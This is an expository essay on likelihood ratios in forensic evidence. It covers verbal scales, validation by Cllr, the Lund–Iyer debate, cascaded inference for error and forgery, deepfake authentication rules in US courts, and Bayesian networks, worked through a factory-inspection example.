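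Marquis and colleagues recommend never giving the phrase without the number, because words have no agreed numerical value, can't be multiplied together as ratios can, and are often misunderstood by readers. They also advise against printing the whole scale in a report, whereas the Regulator requires it so that the court can see where the opinion falls. Marquis and colleagues worry that a reader who sees "weak" at the bottom of the scale will dismiss the evidence, although a small ratio can settle a case that was already nearly decided. They add that people wrongly treat the scale as relative to the type of evidence, when a ratio of 1,000 is equally strong whether it comes from glass or DNA.

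The Regulator's rules would not let the analyst report the factory ratios as numbers. The analyst has no collection of failed factories in which to count misleading certificates, so 0.001 is at best a judgement from experience. The certificate would get a phrase instead, but the phrase would be hard to choose because the certificate's ratio of 950 is close to the boundary between "much more" and "very much more" probable. The press release is also on a boundary. The Regulator also forbids converting a phrase back into a number. This protects a jury from false precision, but it would stop the analyst from combining the four documents by arithmetic. If other people are meant to check the analysis, it seems better to keep the numbers and label each one as a judgement.

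### The international standard

ISO 21043 is the new international standard for forensic science. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) lists its five parts as vocabulary, the recovery and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (ISO, 2025) covers interpretation, whether by human judgement or by a statistical model. Laboratories must have documented methods for interpretation, and must justify and record any departure from them. Validation studies should support the methods.

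The standard requires an examiner who reports a likelihood ratio to assess the probability of the observations under each pair of propositions. It also permits a categorical opinion, such as "this gun fired this bullet", if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) object that this brings back the claims to certainty that likelihood ratios were meant to replace. An examiner can compare a bullet with only a handful of guns, so calling the marks impossible from any other gun means dismissing every untested gun in the world.

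Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept that the clause is logically correct, because an observation that is impossible under the alternative has a probability of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. They object that nothing in the examiner's data can justify the zero, and that the court should decide whether to ignore the untested guns. This objection is persuasive for identifications but less so for exclusions, which are the standard's example of a categorical opinion, because a single clear difference can be enough to rule out a source. The Regulator likewise allows categorical opinions mainly for exclusions and for classifying a material when there is no plausible alternative, and requires the report to indicate how uncertain they are.

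### *R v T*

English judges had already dealt with poor data in *R v T* (2010), an appeal against a murder conviction. Part of the evidence was footwear marks at the scene, which an expert had compared with Nike trainers from T's home. The expert assigned a likelihood ratio of 5 to the pattern of the sole, 10 to the size, 2 to the wear and 1 to the damage, and multiplied them to get 100. In the report for the court, the expert left out this calculation and stated only that there was a "moderate" degree of scientific evidence that the trainers had made the marks.

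The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It considered the figures for how many people owned such shoes too uncertain to support a calculation, and ruled that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios in this way. The court limited the method to DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base, but still allowed footwear experts to give an opinion from experience.

Forensic statisticians objected strongly to the judgment. A 2011 position statement defended the likelihood ratio as the right basis for an expert's opinion, whether or not a large database is available. Morrison (2022), *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, counts 31 authors and supporters for the statement. Berger and others replied separately. Marquis and colleagues quote that reply's advice that "the assessment comes first, the decision about a verbal qualifier comes later", and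 that the jury should hear only the number where an expert has calculated a ratio.

The court had good reason to complain about a hidden calculation, because the defence could not challenge a figure it never saw. But banning the ratio does not remove the need for the data. If an expert testifies from experience that the trainers could have made the marks, the jury learns very little unless it also hears how many other shoes could have made them. The Regulator's 2026 guidance partly satisfies both sides. Under it, experts in every field who evaluate findings should compare how probable those findings are under each proposition, but those without structured data should report the result in words and explain its basis.

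Likelihood ratios still work much better in some forensic fields than in others. According to *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025), the statistician Hal Stern told a workshop that likelihood ratios work well for DNA from a single person and have had some success with the chemical composition of glass. Mixtures of several people's DNA remain difficult, and so do patterns such as fingerprints and tool marks, which have no obvious mathematical representation.

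### Testing ratios on cases with known answers

Researchers test the expert or the software on many cases in which they know the truth, because improbable things sometimes happen and a single ratio can't be right or wrong in the way that a verdict can. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) explains the simplest version of this test, for examiners who decide whether two spent cartridge cases came from the same gun. The ratio for a decision is the proportion of same-gun pairs that received it, divided by the proportion of different-gun pairs that received it. If examiners answered "identification" for 80% of the same-gun pairs and 1% of the different-gun pairs, an identification would have a ratio of 80, regardless of how confident an individual examiner felt.

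For a system that produces its own ratios, the test has to check two things. Ratios should be higher when the first proposition is true than when it is false, and their size should be right. A system that multiplied all its ratios by ten would still rank the cases in the same order, but would badly mislead anyone who used the numbers in Bayes' rule. The usual measure that covers both is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written C<sub>llr</sub>:

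$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{j=1}^{N_0}\log_2\!\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum is over the N₁ test cases in which the first proposition is true, and the second is over the N₀ cases in which its rival is true. The cost is close to zero when the ratios are large in the first group and close to zero in the second. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a cost of exactly 1, so a system with a cost above 1 performs worse than one that provides no information.

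The penalty for confident mistakes is severe. A ratio of 950 gets a penalty of 0.0015 if the factory passed and 9.9 if it failed. Suppose someone tests a system on 100 factories that passed and 100 that failed. The system gives 950 when there is a certificate marked "passed" and 1/950 when there is none. Every factory that passed has a certificate, but so do 10 of those that failed. The system's average penalty is 0.50. If it gave 10 for a certificate instead of 950, its average penalty would fall to 0.24, although it would sort the factories in the same way. The test data support a ratio of 10 because certificates were ten times as common among factories that passed as among those that failed.

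Justifying a very large ratio takes a lot of data. If none of the 100 failed factories had a misleading certificate, the true rate could still easily be as high as 3%, which would make the certificate's ratio about 32. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, someone would need to check around 3,000 failed factories and find no misleading certificates. The Regulator similarly notes that a ratio above 1,000 for a single observation seems unlikely without a relevant, high-quality dataset.

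Test results also have to apply to the case at hand. Stern pointed out that studies of many examiners describe the discipline as a whole, not the individual expert or the particular comparison. Results from clear fingerprints are a poor guide to how accurately an examiner will match a smudged one from a crime scene, so somebody has to judge which test cases are similar enough.

### Whose ratio is it?

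Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the American standards agency NIST, raised a more basic objection. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should change their mind. The prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds must all belong to that person. When a juror multiplies their own prior odds by an expert's ratio, the result is a hybrid:

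posterior odds (juror) = prior odds (juror) × likelihood ratio (expert)

Nothing in the theory supports this. The expert's announcement of a ratio is itself new evidence to a juror, who should ask how probable that announcement would be under each proposition.

The expert's ratio might still be a good substitute if any sensible person would arrive at roughly the same number. Lund and Iyer argue that this often isn't so, partly because a proposition usually covers several scenarios. In general,

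$$LR = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,P(E \mid H_{1i})}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E \mid H_{0j})}$$

where H₁ᵢ is one way for the first hypothesis to be true, H₀ⱼ is one way for its rival to be true, and each weight w is the probability of that scenario if the hypothesis is true. The weights are prior judgements, so the common division of labour, in which the expert supplies the ratio and the court supplies the priors, is not as clean as it looks. Two people could agree on how probable the factory's certificate is in every scenario and still get different ratios, because they disagree about how many failing companies are dishonest.

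The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of statistical model. Lund and Iyer propose that experts arrange their possible assumptions in a lattice, from the most restrictive to the least, and work out the range of ratios that each set allows. The ranges widen as the assumptions loosen, and they call the result an uncertainty pyramid. They tried this on a textbook problem about whether glass on a suspect came from a broken window, using measurements of how strongly the glass bends light. The textbook assumed that measurements from one window follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. Using 49 measurements from a single window, Lund and Iyer found that many other curves were plausible and that the ratio changed substantially from one to another.

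Their other example used 10,000 simulated fingers and a program that scores the similarity of two prints. Among 100,000 pairs from different fingers, no score was higher than 36, so for a score of 37 the data set a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. If an expert reports a single ratio for such a score, that ratio comes from the shape of the chosen curve.

In one reply, *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call the objection a straw man. They agree that the hybrid equation is indefensible, but say that to their knowledge nobody has recommended it. In court the expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines, and the jury then accepts, rejects or modifies it. Experts already explore how their assumptions affect the result, and the range of statistical models often accounts for only a small part of the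 variation. Gittelson and colleagues also fear that demands for a full uncertainty analysis will push experts back to categorical conclusions, which have no such analysis either.

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a commentary on the original paper, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) answer with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. Let x be the probability of the evidence under one proposition and y its probability under the other, and let the value of the evidence be some function f(x, y). Now add an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, with probability θ. The two probabilities become θx and θy, but the value of the evidence can't change, so f(x, y) = f(θx, θy) for every θ. This holds only if f depends only on the ratio x/y. If one accepts the premises, any measure of the value of evidence therefore has to be based on the likelihood ratio. The proof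 is a good answer to someone who wants to replace the ratio with a different measure, but it doesn't meet the objection about whose ratio to use, because x and y are still somebody's probabilities.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) quote earlier publications to answer the charge that they attacked a straw man. Robertson, a co-author of the reply by Gittelson and colleagues, wrote with Vignaux in 1992 that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Biedermann, a co-author of the commentary that contains Good's proof, and others suggested very similar wording for a report in 2018. Lund and Iyer seem to be right here. Even if every specialist knows that jurors must form their own ratio, a juror who hears that the evidence multiplies the odds by a thousand will naturally multiply their own odds by a thousand.

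The remaining disagreement is about what experts should give recipients. Gittelson and colleagues want a ratio, with an explanation of how the expert reached it. Lund and Iyer prefer the test data, so that recipients can see how often the expert or program gives such a result when each proposition is true. An expert could supply both, which would at least let recipients check one against the other.

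There are no test data for the factory's certificate, but a reader who has the two probabilities can try other values. If the chance of such a certificate after a fail is 0.01 instead of 0.001, and everything else stays the same, the probability of a pass falls from 0.999 to 0.991. If the chance is 0.1, the probability of a pass falls to 0.91.

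## Allowing for error, lies and tampering

To decide whether 0.001 is a reasonable chance of finding a certificate marked "passed" after a failed inspection, an analyst has to consider how this could happen. The inspectorate might have made a clerical error, an inspector might have taken a bribe, or somebody might have edited the PDF.

Cascaded inference accounts for error, lies and tampering in a likelihood ratio by reasoning in stages. For example, a PDF is evidence that an inspectorate reported a pass, the report is evidence that the event it describes took place, and the event is evidence for or against the hypothesis.

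### From the report to the event

Schum and Martin's 1982 article *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* uses the example of a witness who says that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. Let D be the event that the defendant was there, and D* the witness's statement. The court has only the statement, which the witness might have made whether or not D happened. The witness has a hit rate h, which is the probability of making the statement if D happened, and a false-alarm rate f, which is the probability of making it if D did not happen.

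There are therefore two ways for the statement to arise under any hypothesis H, and Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, adds them together:

$$P(D^* \mid H) = h\,P(D \mid H) + f\,[1 - P(D \mid H)]$$

Writing p₁ for the probability of D under the first hypothesis and p₀ for its probability under the rival, the likelihood ratio for the statement is

$$LR = \frac{h\,p_1 + f\,(1-p_1)}{h\,p_0 + f\,(1-p_0)}$$

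For a perfect witness (h = 1 and f = 0), this reduces to p₁/p₀, the ratio for the event itself. If h and f are equal, the witness is equally likely to report the event whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1.

Suppose a guilty defendant must have been at the scene, and an innocent one had a 1% chance of being there. If we knew for certain that the defendant was there, the likelihood ratio for guilt would be 100. If we instead rely on a fairly good witness who says so, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.0585, or about 15.

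The loss is greater for rarer events. Suppose the same witness says that the defendant bought a crowbar the day before a burglary, which 10% of guilty defendants and 0.1% of innocent ones would have done. The purchase itself again has a ratio of 100, but the witness's report of it has a ratio of only 2.7, because false alarms now account for much of the probability of the report under both hypotheses. Schum and Martin point out that an analyst therefore needs both p₁ and p₀, not just their ratio.

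In the factory example the reported event is practically the same as the hypothesis, so p₁ = 1, p₀ = 0 and the ratio is h/f. The certificate's ratio of 950 is its hit rate of 0.95 divided by its false-alarm rate of 0.001. The former inspector has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, which gives the ratio of 8 in favour of a fail.

People find this hard to do in their heads. Johnson gave 22 American soldiers, newly trained to interpret images, reports from sources of known reliability and asked for their odds on two hypotheses. Their odds were mostly too cautious, but became too confident when the source was least reliable. The soldiers seemed to judge how strong the evidence would be if the report were true, then multiply by the source's reliability. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, a ratio of 99, and the source is right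 80% of the time. Multiplying 99 by 0.8 gives 79, but the correct ratio is 3.9.

### What can be wrong with a source

Schum divides a witness's credibility into three components. Veracity is whether the witness believes what they say. Objectivity is whether they based that belief on what they observed rather than on what they expected or wanted. Observational sensitivity is whether their senses and the conditions at the time were good enough for an accurate observation. The former inspector might be lying because of a grudge, might have assumed that a factory with a bad record would fail again, or might have seen only a draft of the result.

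A document or photograph has no beliefs, so the questions are whether it is authentic (is what it appears to be) and accurate (represents the facts correctly). The factory's certificate is authentic if the inspectorate issued it and nobody has altered it. An authentic certificate can still be inaccurate, for example if a clerk entered the wrong result.

These components affect the ratio through the hit rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f, and f usually matters much more. If the certificate's hit rate fell from 0.95 to 0.8, its ratio would fall only from 950 to 800. If its false-alarm rate instead rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio would fall from 950 to 95.

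Schum and Martin distinguish bias from dishonesty. For them, a biased witness prefers to give or withhold certain testimony, as a close friend of the defendant might, but may still be telling the truth. They show that a poor observer who is reluctant to testify can be worth as much as a sharp observer who is eager to. A reluctant witness rarely comes forward without a good reason, and so raises few false alarms.

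Their full formula also lets h and f differ between the hypotheses. A witness's willingness to report an event can then be evidence beyond the event itself. If the company's press release had announced that the factory failed, that would be strong evidence that it did fail, because the company would have almost no reason to say so if the factory had passed.

### The false-positive formula

DNA evidence is a good test of how much error matters, because a coincidental match can be extremely unlikely. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the attacker's DNA completely from the victim's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

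Thompson, Taroni and Aitken published a formula in 2003 for including such errors, and Probably?'s *False positives in DNA identification 3* derives it line by line. It is the cascaded ratio with some simplifications. The hypotheses are that the sample came from the suspect and that it came from somebody else. The event is a true match between the two profiles, and the report is the laboratory's announcement of a match. If the suspect is the source, the profiles certainly match, so p₁ = 1. If not, they match by coincidence with a probability called the random match probability, or RMP, so p₀ = RMP. Assume that the laboratory never misses a true match, so h = 1. The remaining quantity, f, is the false positive probability, or FPP, which is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. Substituting these values gives

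$$LR = \frac{1}{RMP + FPP\,(1 - RMP)}$$

With an RMP of one in a million and an FPP of one in a thousand, the ratio is about 999. An expert who ignored laboratory error would have reported a million. A more discriminating test, with an RMP of one in a billion, would raise the ratio only to about 1,000. The ratio depends mostly on the larger of the two probabilities, so once a coincidence is much less likely than a mistake, reducing the chance of a coincidence further barely raises the ratio.

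A reported match can be more likely false than true even when the false positive probability is low. Suppose police find a suspect by searching a database, the prior odds that the suspect is the source are 1 to 1,000, and one person in a billion shares the profile. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons between different profiles, the likelihood ratio is about 100 and the posterior odds are only 1 to 10. Concluding from the 1% error rate that the match is 99% certain to be true is nearly the same mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy.

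### A forged certificate

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on any item that somebody could fake. Suppose a forged item of this kind would appear with probability t whichever hypothesis is true. The probability of the evidence is then at least t under the rival hypothesis, and it can't be more than 1 under the first, so

$$LR \le \frac{1}{t}$$

However good a genuine certificate would be as evidence, a 2% chance of forgery limits the ratio to 50.

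To rework the factory's certificate, treat the original 0.001 as the chance that the inspectorate itself would issue a misleading certificate by mistake. With a 2% chance of forgery either way, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.95}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.951}{0.02098} \approx 45$$

But a company whose factory failed has much more reason to forge a certificate than one whose factory passed. If the chance of forgery is 10% after a fail and 1% after a pass, perhaps because a company has lost the original, the ratio is

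$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.95}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.9505}{0.1009} \approx 9.4$$

The table shows the effect on the whole case, with even prior odds and the other three ratios unchanged, so the copied article is still counted.

| Chance of forgery after a pass | Chance of forgery after a fail | Certificate's ratio | Probability that the factory passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 0.999 |
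| 2% | 2% | 45 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.4 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 30% | 3.2 | 0.78 |

When the two chances differ, the chance of forgery under the rival hypothesis sets the ceiling, so the average forgery rate can be very misleading. Suppose 95% of all factories pass, and passing and failing factories forge certificates at the rates in the third row. Then 1.45% of factories have a forged certificate. An analyst who used that average under both hypotheses would give the certificate a ratio of about 61, more than six times the correct value.

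Some forgeries don't weaken the certificate as evidence. A competitor might forge certificates marked "failed", which would raise the overall forgery rate but give no reason to doubt one marked "passed". The assessment should therefore depend on who would want this particular document to exist if the hypothesis were false, and whether they could have made it.

### Where the rates come from

The best way to estimate a laboratory's error rate is a blind test, in which somebody submits samples with known answers as if they came from a real case. In the early 2000s most tests of American DNA laboratories were not blind, and many used samples that were easier than casework. Estimates of the false positive rate ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A study for the US National Institute of Justice estimated that two blind tests a year at 150 laboratories would cost between $450,000 and $3 million.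 Even a good estimate of the average error rate would need adjusting for the case at hand.

Forgery rates are harder to find. The inspectorate could estimate the relevant rate by checking what share of the factories it had failed displayed a certificate marked "passed". This would miss any forgery that a company showed only to selected customers.

Statistics from the courts are even less suitable. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a January survey of American federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, meaning a convincing fake made with AI. The survey counted judges rather than exhibits, included challenges that may be mistaken, and missed any fake that nobody noticed. In one Texas case, fabricated audiovisual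 material from an informant led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI was involved. The court records contain no ruling on whether the material was authentic, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

An analyst with no data on forgery rates can calculate how common forgery would have to be to change the conclusion. If the chance of forgery after a pass is 1% and the other factory ratios are unchanged, the probability of a pass stays above 0.95 as long as the chance of forgery after a fail is below about 5.5%, and above 0.90 as long as it is below about 12%. A reader who doesn't know the true rate may still have a view on whether one failed company in eight would forge a certificate.

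Including a forgery rate is better than leaving forgery out, even if the rate is as much a guess as the 0.001, because leaving it out amounts to assuming a rate of zero, which nobody would defend. Capping the ratio also requires only a lower limit on the forgery rate. If at least 1% of failed companies would forge a certificate, the ratio is at most 100, whether the true rate is 1% or 20%.

When the answer depends heavily on the rate, looking for different evidence is usually better than refining a guess at the rate. An entry in the inspectorate's public register would be useful because a company that can edit a PDF probably can't edit the register.

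### Signed records

A signed provenance record reduces the chance of forgery more directly. The issuer attaches a cryptographic signature and a history to the file, and software can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The best-known standard for images, video and other media is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

If the inspectorate signs its certificates, a forger has to steal its key, bribe somebody with access to it, or trick the reader into trusting another signer. Suppose this reduces the chance of a convincing forgery to 0.1% after a fail and practically zero after a pass. The certificate's ratio then rises back to about 475. Even perfect signing could not raise it above 950, because signatures improve what Schum calls authenticity but not accuracy, and the inspectorate would sign its own mistakes too.

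A missing signature is informative only if genuine documents normally have one. If the inspectorate signs 99% of its certificates and a forger can't sign any, a forged certificate is 100 times as likely to be unsigned as a genuine one. If the inspectorate signs only 10%, a forged certificate is only 1.1 times as likely to be unsigned. Genuine files can also lose their signatures innocently, for example when somebody takes a screenshot.

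Brinsa describes an October 2026 meeting at which Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI who works with C2PA, told the committee on federal evidence rules that AI companies each have their own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Anderson also did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. Brinsa concludes that courts will rely more on a file's history, which gives an advantage to whoever holds that history. This worry seems fair, because the company in the factory example could easily produce the original email and editing history of its press release, whereas a former inspector may have lost access to everything on leaving the job.

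### When several sources agree or conflict

Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, deal with several unreliable sources who all report on whether the same event happened. They assume that the reports are suitably independent and that the sources' reporting behaviour is not itself evidence about the hypothesis. For source i, let aᵢ be the probability of the report it actually made if the event happened, and bᵢ the probability of that report if the event did not happen. Under these assumptions the combined ratio is

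$$LR = \frac{p_1 \prod a_i + (1-p_1)\prod b_i}{p_0 \prod a_i + (1-p_0)\prod b_i}$$

where ∏ means multiplying over all the sources.

Suppose two witnesses, each with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, say that the defendant was at the scene. One alone had a ratio of about 15. The formula gives a combined ratio of 77, so the second witness multiplies the ratio by about 5. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give 237, which is too high because even certain knowledge of the defendant's presence has a ratio of only 100. If the second witness instead says that the defendant was not there, the combined ratio is 1.9. The two reports don't quite cancel, because these witnesses are more likely to miss someone who was there than to report someone who was not.

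Schum and Martin tested whether people make this adjustment. When 20 people gave an overall ratio for each witness in an invented case, they gave a second witness who repeated the first about the same weight as the first, and some treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, the second witness counted for much less. Part of the improvement may come from the formula itself, which discounts a repeated report when the first witness is credible, but people still had to supply probabilities that justified the discount.

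A stronger assumption is that the sources have not influenced each other and do not share a fault. *Observer Reliability and Human Inference* (Schum and Pfeiffer, 1973) states the condition that the sources do not "collaborate". When this assumption fails, unanimity can be a warning sign.

Suppose several inspectors test a factory's air, and each has a 90% chance of getting the right answer. There is also a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with the detector they share so that it always reads "safe". If n inspectors all report that the air is safe, the ratio is

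$$LR = \frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9^n}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^n}$$

One inspector gives a ratio of 8.3 and three give 67, but the ratio then falls to 36 for ten inspectors, 13 for twenty and 1.5 for fifty. Inspectors who are each wrong 10% of the time should sometimes disagree even when the air is safe, so tampering explains fifty identical answers better than a working detector does.

A single dissenter can therefore strengthen the majority's case. If nine of the ten inspectors report "safe" and one reports "unsafe", the dissent rules out the tampered detector, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 43 million. No real case would justify so high a ratio, since some other fault could mislead nine inspectors and miss the tenth. But the dissent still strengthens the majority's case, provided that the suspected tampering would have prevented it.

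In the factory case, all three documents in favour of a pass could have come from the company if it forged the certificate. We would therefore expect them to agree whether the company was honest or dishonest. A Bayesian network can represent both this shared origin and the copying of the press release.

### Authentication rules in American courts

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for whether an item is authentic enough for a jury in an American federal court to see. The party offering the item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. According to a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), this system depends on the assumption that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't.

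State courts have similar rules. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, reports on *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse. The victim had received a video of the abuse, and she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand in it. The police never found the device that recorded it. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that the mere possibility of manipulation was not enough to exclude it.

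The ruling fits the arithmetic reasonably well. The relevant t is the chance that somebody would produce a fake with all of these details, and few people would have had both the knowledge and a motive. Even a general forgery rate of 1% would allow a ratio of up to 100, so a video isn't worthless just because videos can be faked.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for fabrications made with generative AI. A party that challenges an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that it is fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness vouching for the item would not ordinarily be enough for this, because a good fake can fool the witness.

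Brinsa writes that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a missing original. Most of these are ancillary evidence about the file's history, not flaws that a viewer could see or hear. The first stage spares courts from investigating every video, but it could be hard on a party who has only a copy and no access to the file's history.

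The committee's draft note also discusses the "liar's dividend", the danger that juries will stop trusting any evidence because fakes exist. It relies on judges' existing powers to exclude general demonstrations that faking is easy and to stop lawyers from alleging fabrication without a basis.

Another draft, Rule 707, concerns evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a face-recognition result. If no expert testifies, the party would have to show that the output meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, and to require an expert except in unusual circumstances. It then decided to consult technical experts before publishing the new version.

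Neither rule is in force. The committee considers Rule 901(c) unnecessary for now because judges have reported few disputes, but it wants a text ready in case that changes. It heard from a panel of deepfake experts on 15 October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, partly because they can't agree how to define AI.

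If Rule 707 came into force, a party who offered the assistant's conclusion about the factory without calling an expert would probably have to satisfy the rule. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

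## Combining connected evidence in a Bayesian network

The factory calculation has so far given each of the four documents its own likelihood ratio and multiplied them together. This is safe only if the documents are conditionally independent. For any two items of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the ratio for both together is

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H_0)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1 \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_0)}$$

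The last fraction is the second item's likelihood ratio given the first item. If the items are conditionally independent, it equals the second item's likelihood ratio on its own.

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, make this assumption in a case based on a real Californian one. A police officer saw a man running from a park where somebody had just stabbed a drug dealer to death. The man is either the killer or a witness who had gone there to buy drugs. Mortera and Thompson assign these probabilities:

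| Item of evidence | If he is the killer | If he is a witness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ran from the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| He had the victim's blood on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A local resident saw nobody else nearby | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| He refused to answer police questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

The ratios multiply to about 38, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become a probability of 0.97 that he is the killer. But a witness who distrusts the police would probably both run and stay silent. If he could be such a witness, his silence has a likelihood ratio below 3 once we know that he ran.

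The news article in the factory example violates independence much more clearly. It copies the press release, so its ratio is about 1 once we have the press release, and multiplying by another 3 counts the company's announcement twice. If ten outlets had copied the press release and we multiplied by 3 for each, we would get a combined ratio of 59,049 from a single company's announcement.

With the certificate's ratio at 9.4, which allows for forgery, the posterior odds with and without the article are

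$$9.4 \times 3 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 10.6 \qquad\qquad 9.4 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 3.5$$

so removing the article lowers the probability of a pass from 0.91 to 0.78, a much larger drop than when the certificate had a ratio of 950.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Connections between pieces of evidence, such as one document being a copy of another, are harder to keep track of when there is more evidence. A Bayesian network requires the analyst to write them down. It has a node for each uncertain variable, and an arrow from one node to another if the first directly affects the probability of the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, or a prior probability if it has no parents.

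Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, in *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, give a small example with three nodes. Either X left fingerprints at a crime scene (prior probability 0.2) or not, and either the laboratory mixed up its samples (0.001) or not. Both nodes have an arrow to the third, which is whether the laboratory reports a match with X:

| Probability of a reported match | X left fingerprints | X did not |
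|---|---|---|
| No mix-up | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Mix-up | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To update the network, the user enters the values of the observed nodes, and software recalculates the probabilities of all the others. With these tables, a reported match raises the probability that X left fingerprints from 0.2 to 0.996. If somebody then discovers that the laboratory mixed up its samples, the probability falls back to 0.2, because after a mix-up a match is equally likely whether or not X left fingerprints.

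This effect is called explaining away. Fingerprints and mix-ups are unrelated until there is a match to explain, after which evidence for one explanation counts against the other. Two effects of a common cause behave the opposite way. They are connected while the cause is unknown and become independent once it is known, unless something else links them.

Arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from cause to effect, so they point from a hypothesis to a document, the reverse of a Wigmore chart. Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of graphical methods*, suggest that the causal direction may be more stable and easier to specify. The calculation can still run against the arrows, from the documents to the hypothesis.

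A missing arrow is an assumption too. Once a node's parents are fixed, the node must be independent of everything except its own descendants. The probability of any complete set of values is then a product with one factor for each node:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A network for the factory needs arrows from the inspection result to the certificate, the press release and the former inspector's statement. The article gets an arrow only from the press release. Once the press release is known, the article doesn't change the probability of the inspection result, so the software automatically avoids counting the same evidence twice.

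### A hidden common cause

The 0.78 still treats the certificate and the press release as conditionally independent. But a company that forges a certificate to hide a failure would surely announce a pass as well. To represent this, add a node for whether the company is concealing a failure. It has an arrow from the result and arrows to both documents. Concealment always produces a forged certificate and a press release, and the other probabilities are:

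| | If the factory passed | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The company is concealing a failure | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Certificate, without concealment | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Press release, without concealment | 0.899 | 0.222 |

It may seem odd that a company could conceal a failure after a pass, but it might wrongly believe that its factory had failed.

These figures leave each document's own ratio as it was. The press release, for example, has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.899 = 0.90 after a pass and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.30 after a fail, so its ratio is still 3. For the two documents together, however, the ratio is

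$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.899}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \times 0.222} = \frac{0.8555}{0.1002} \approx 8.5$$

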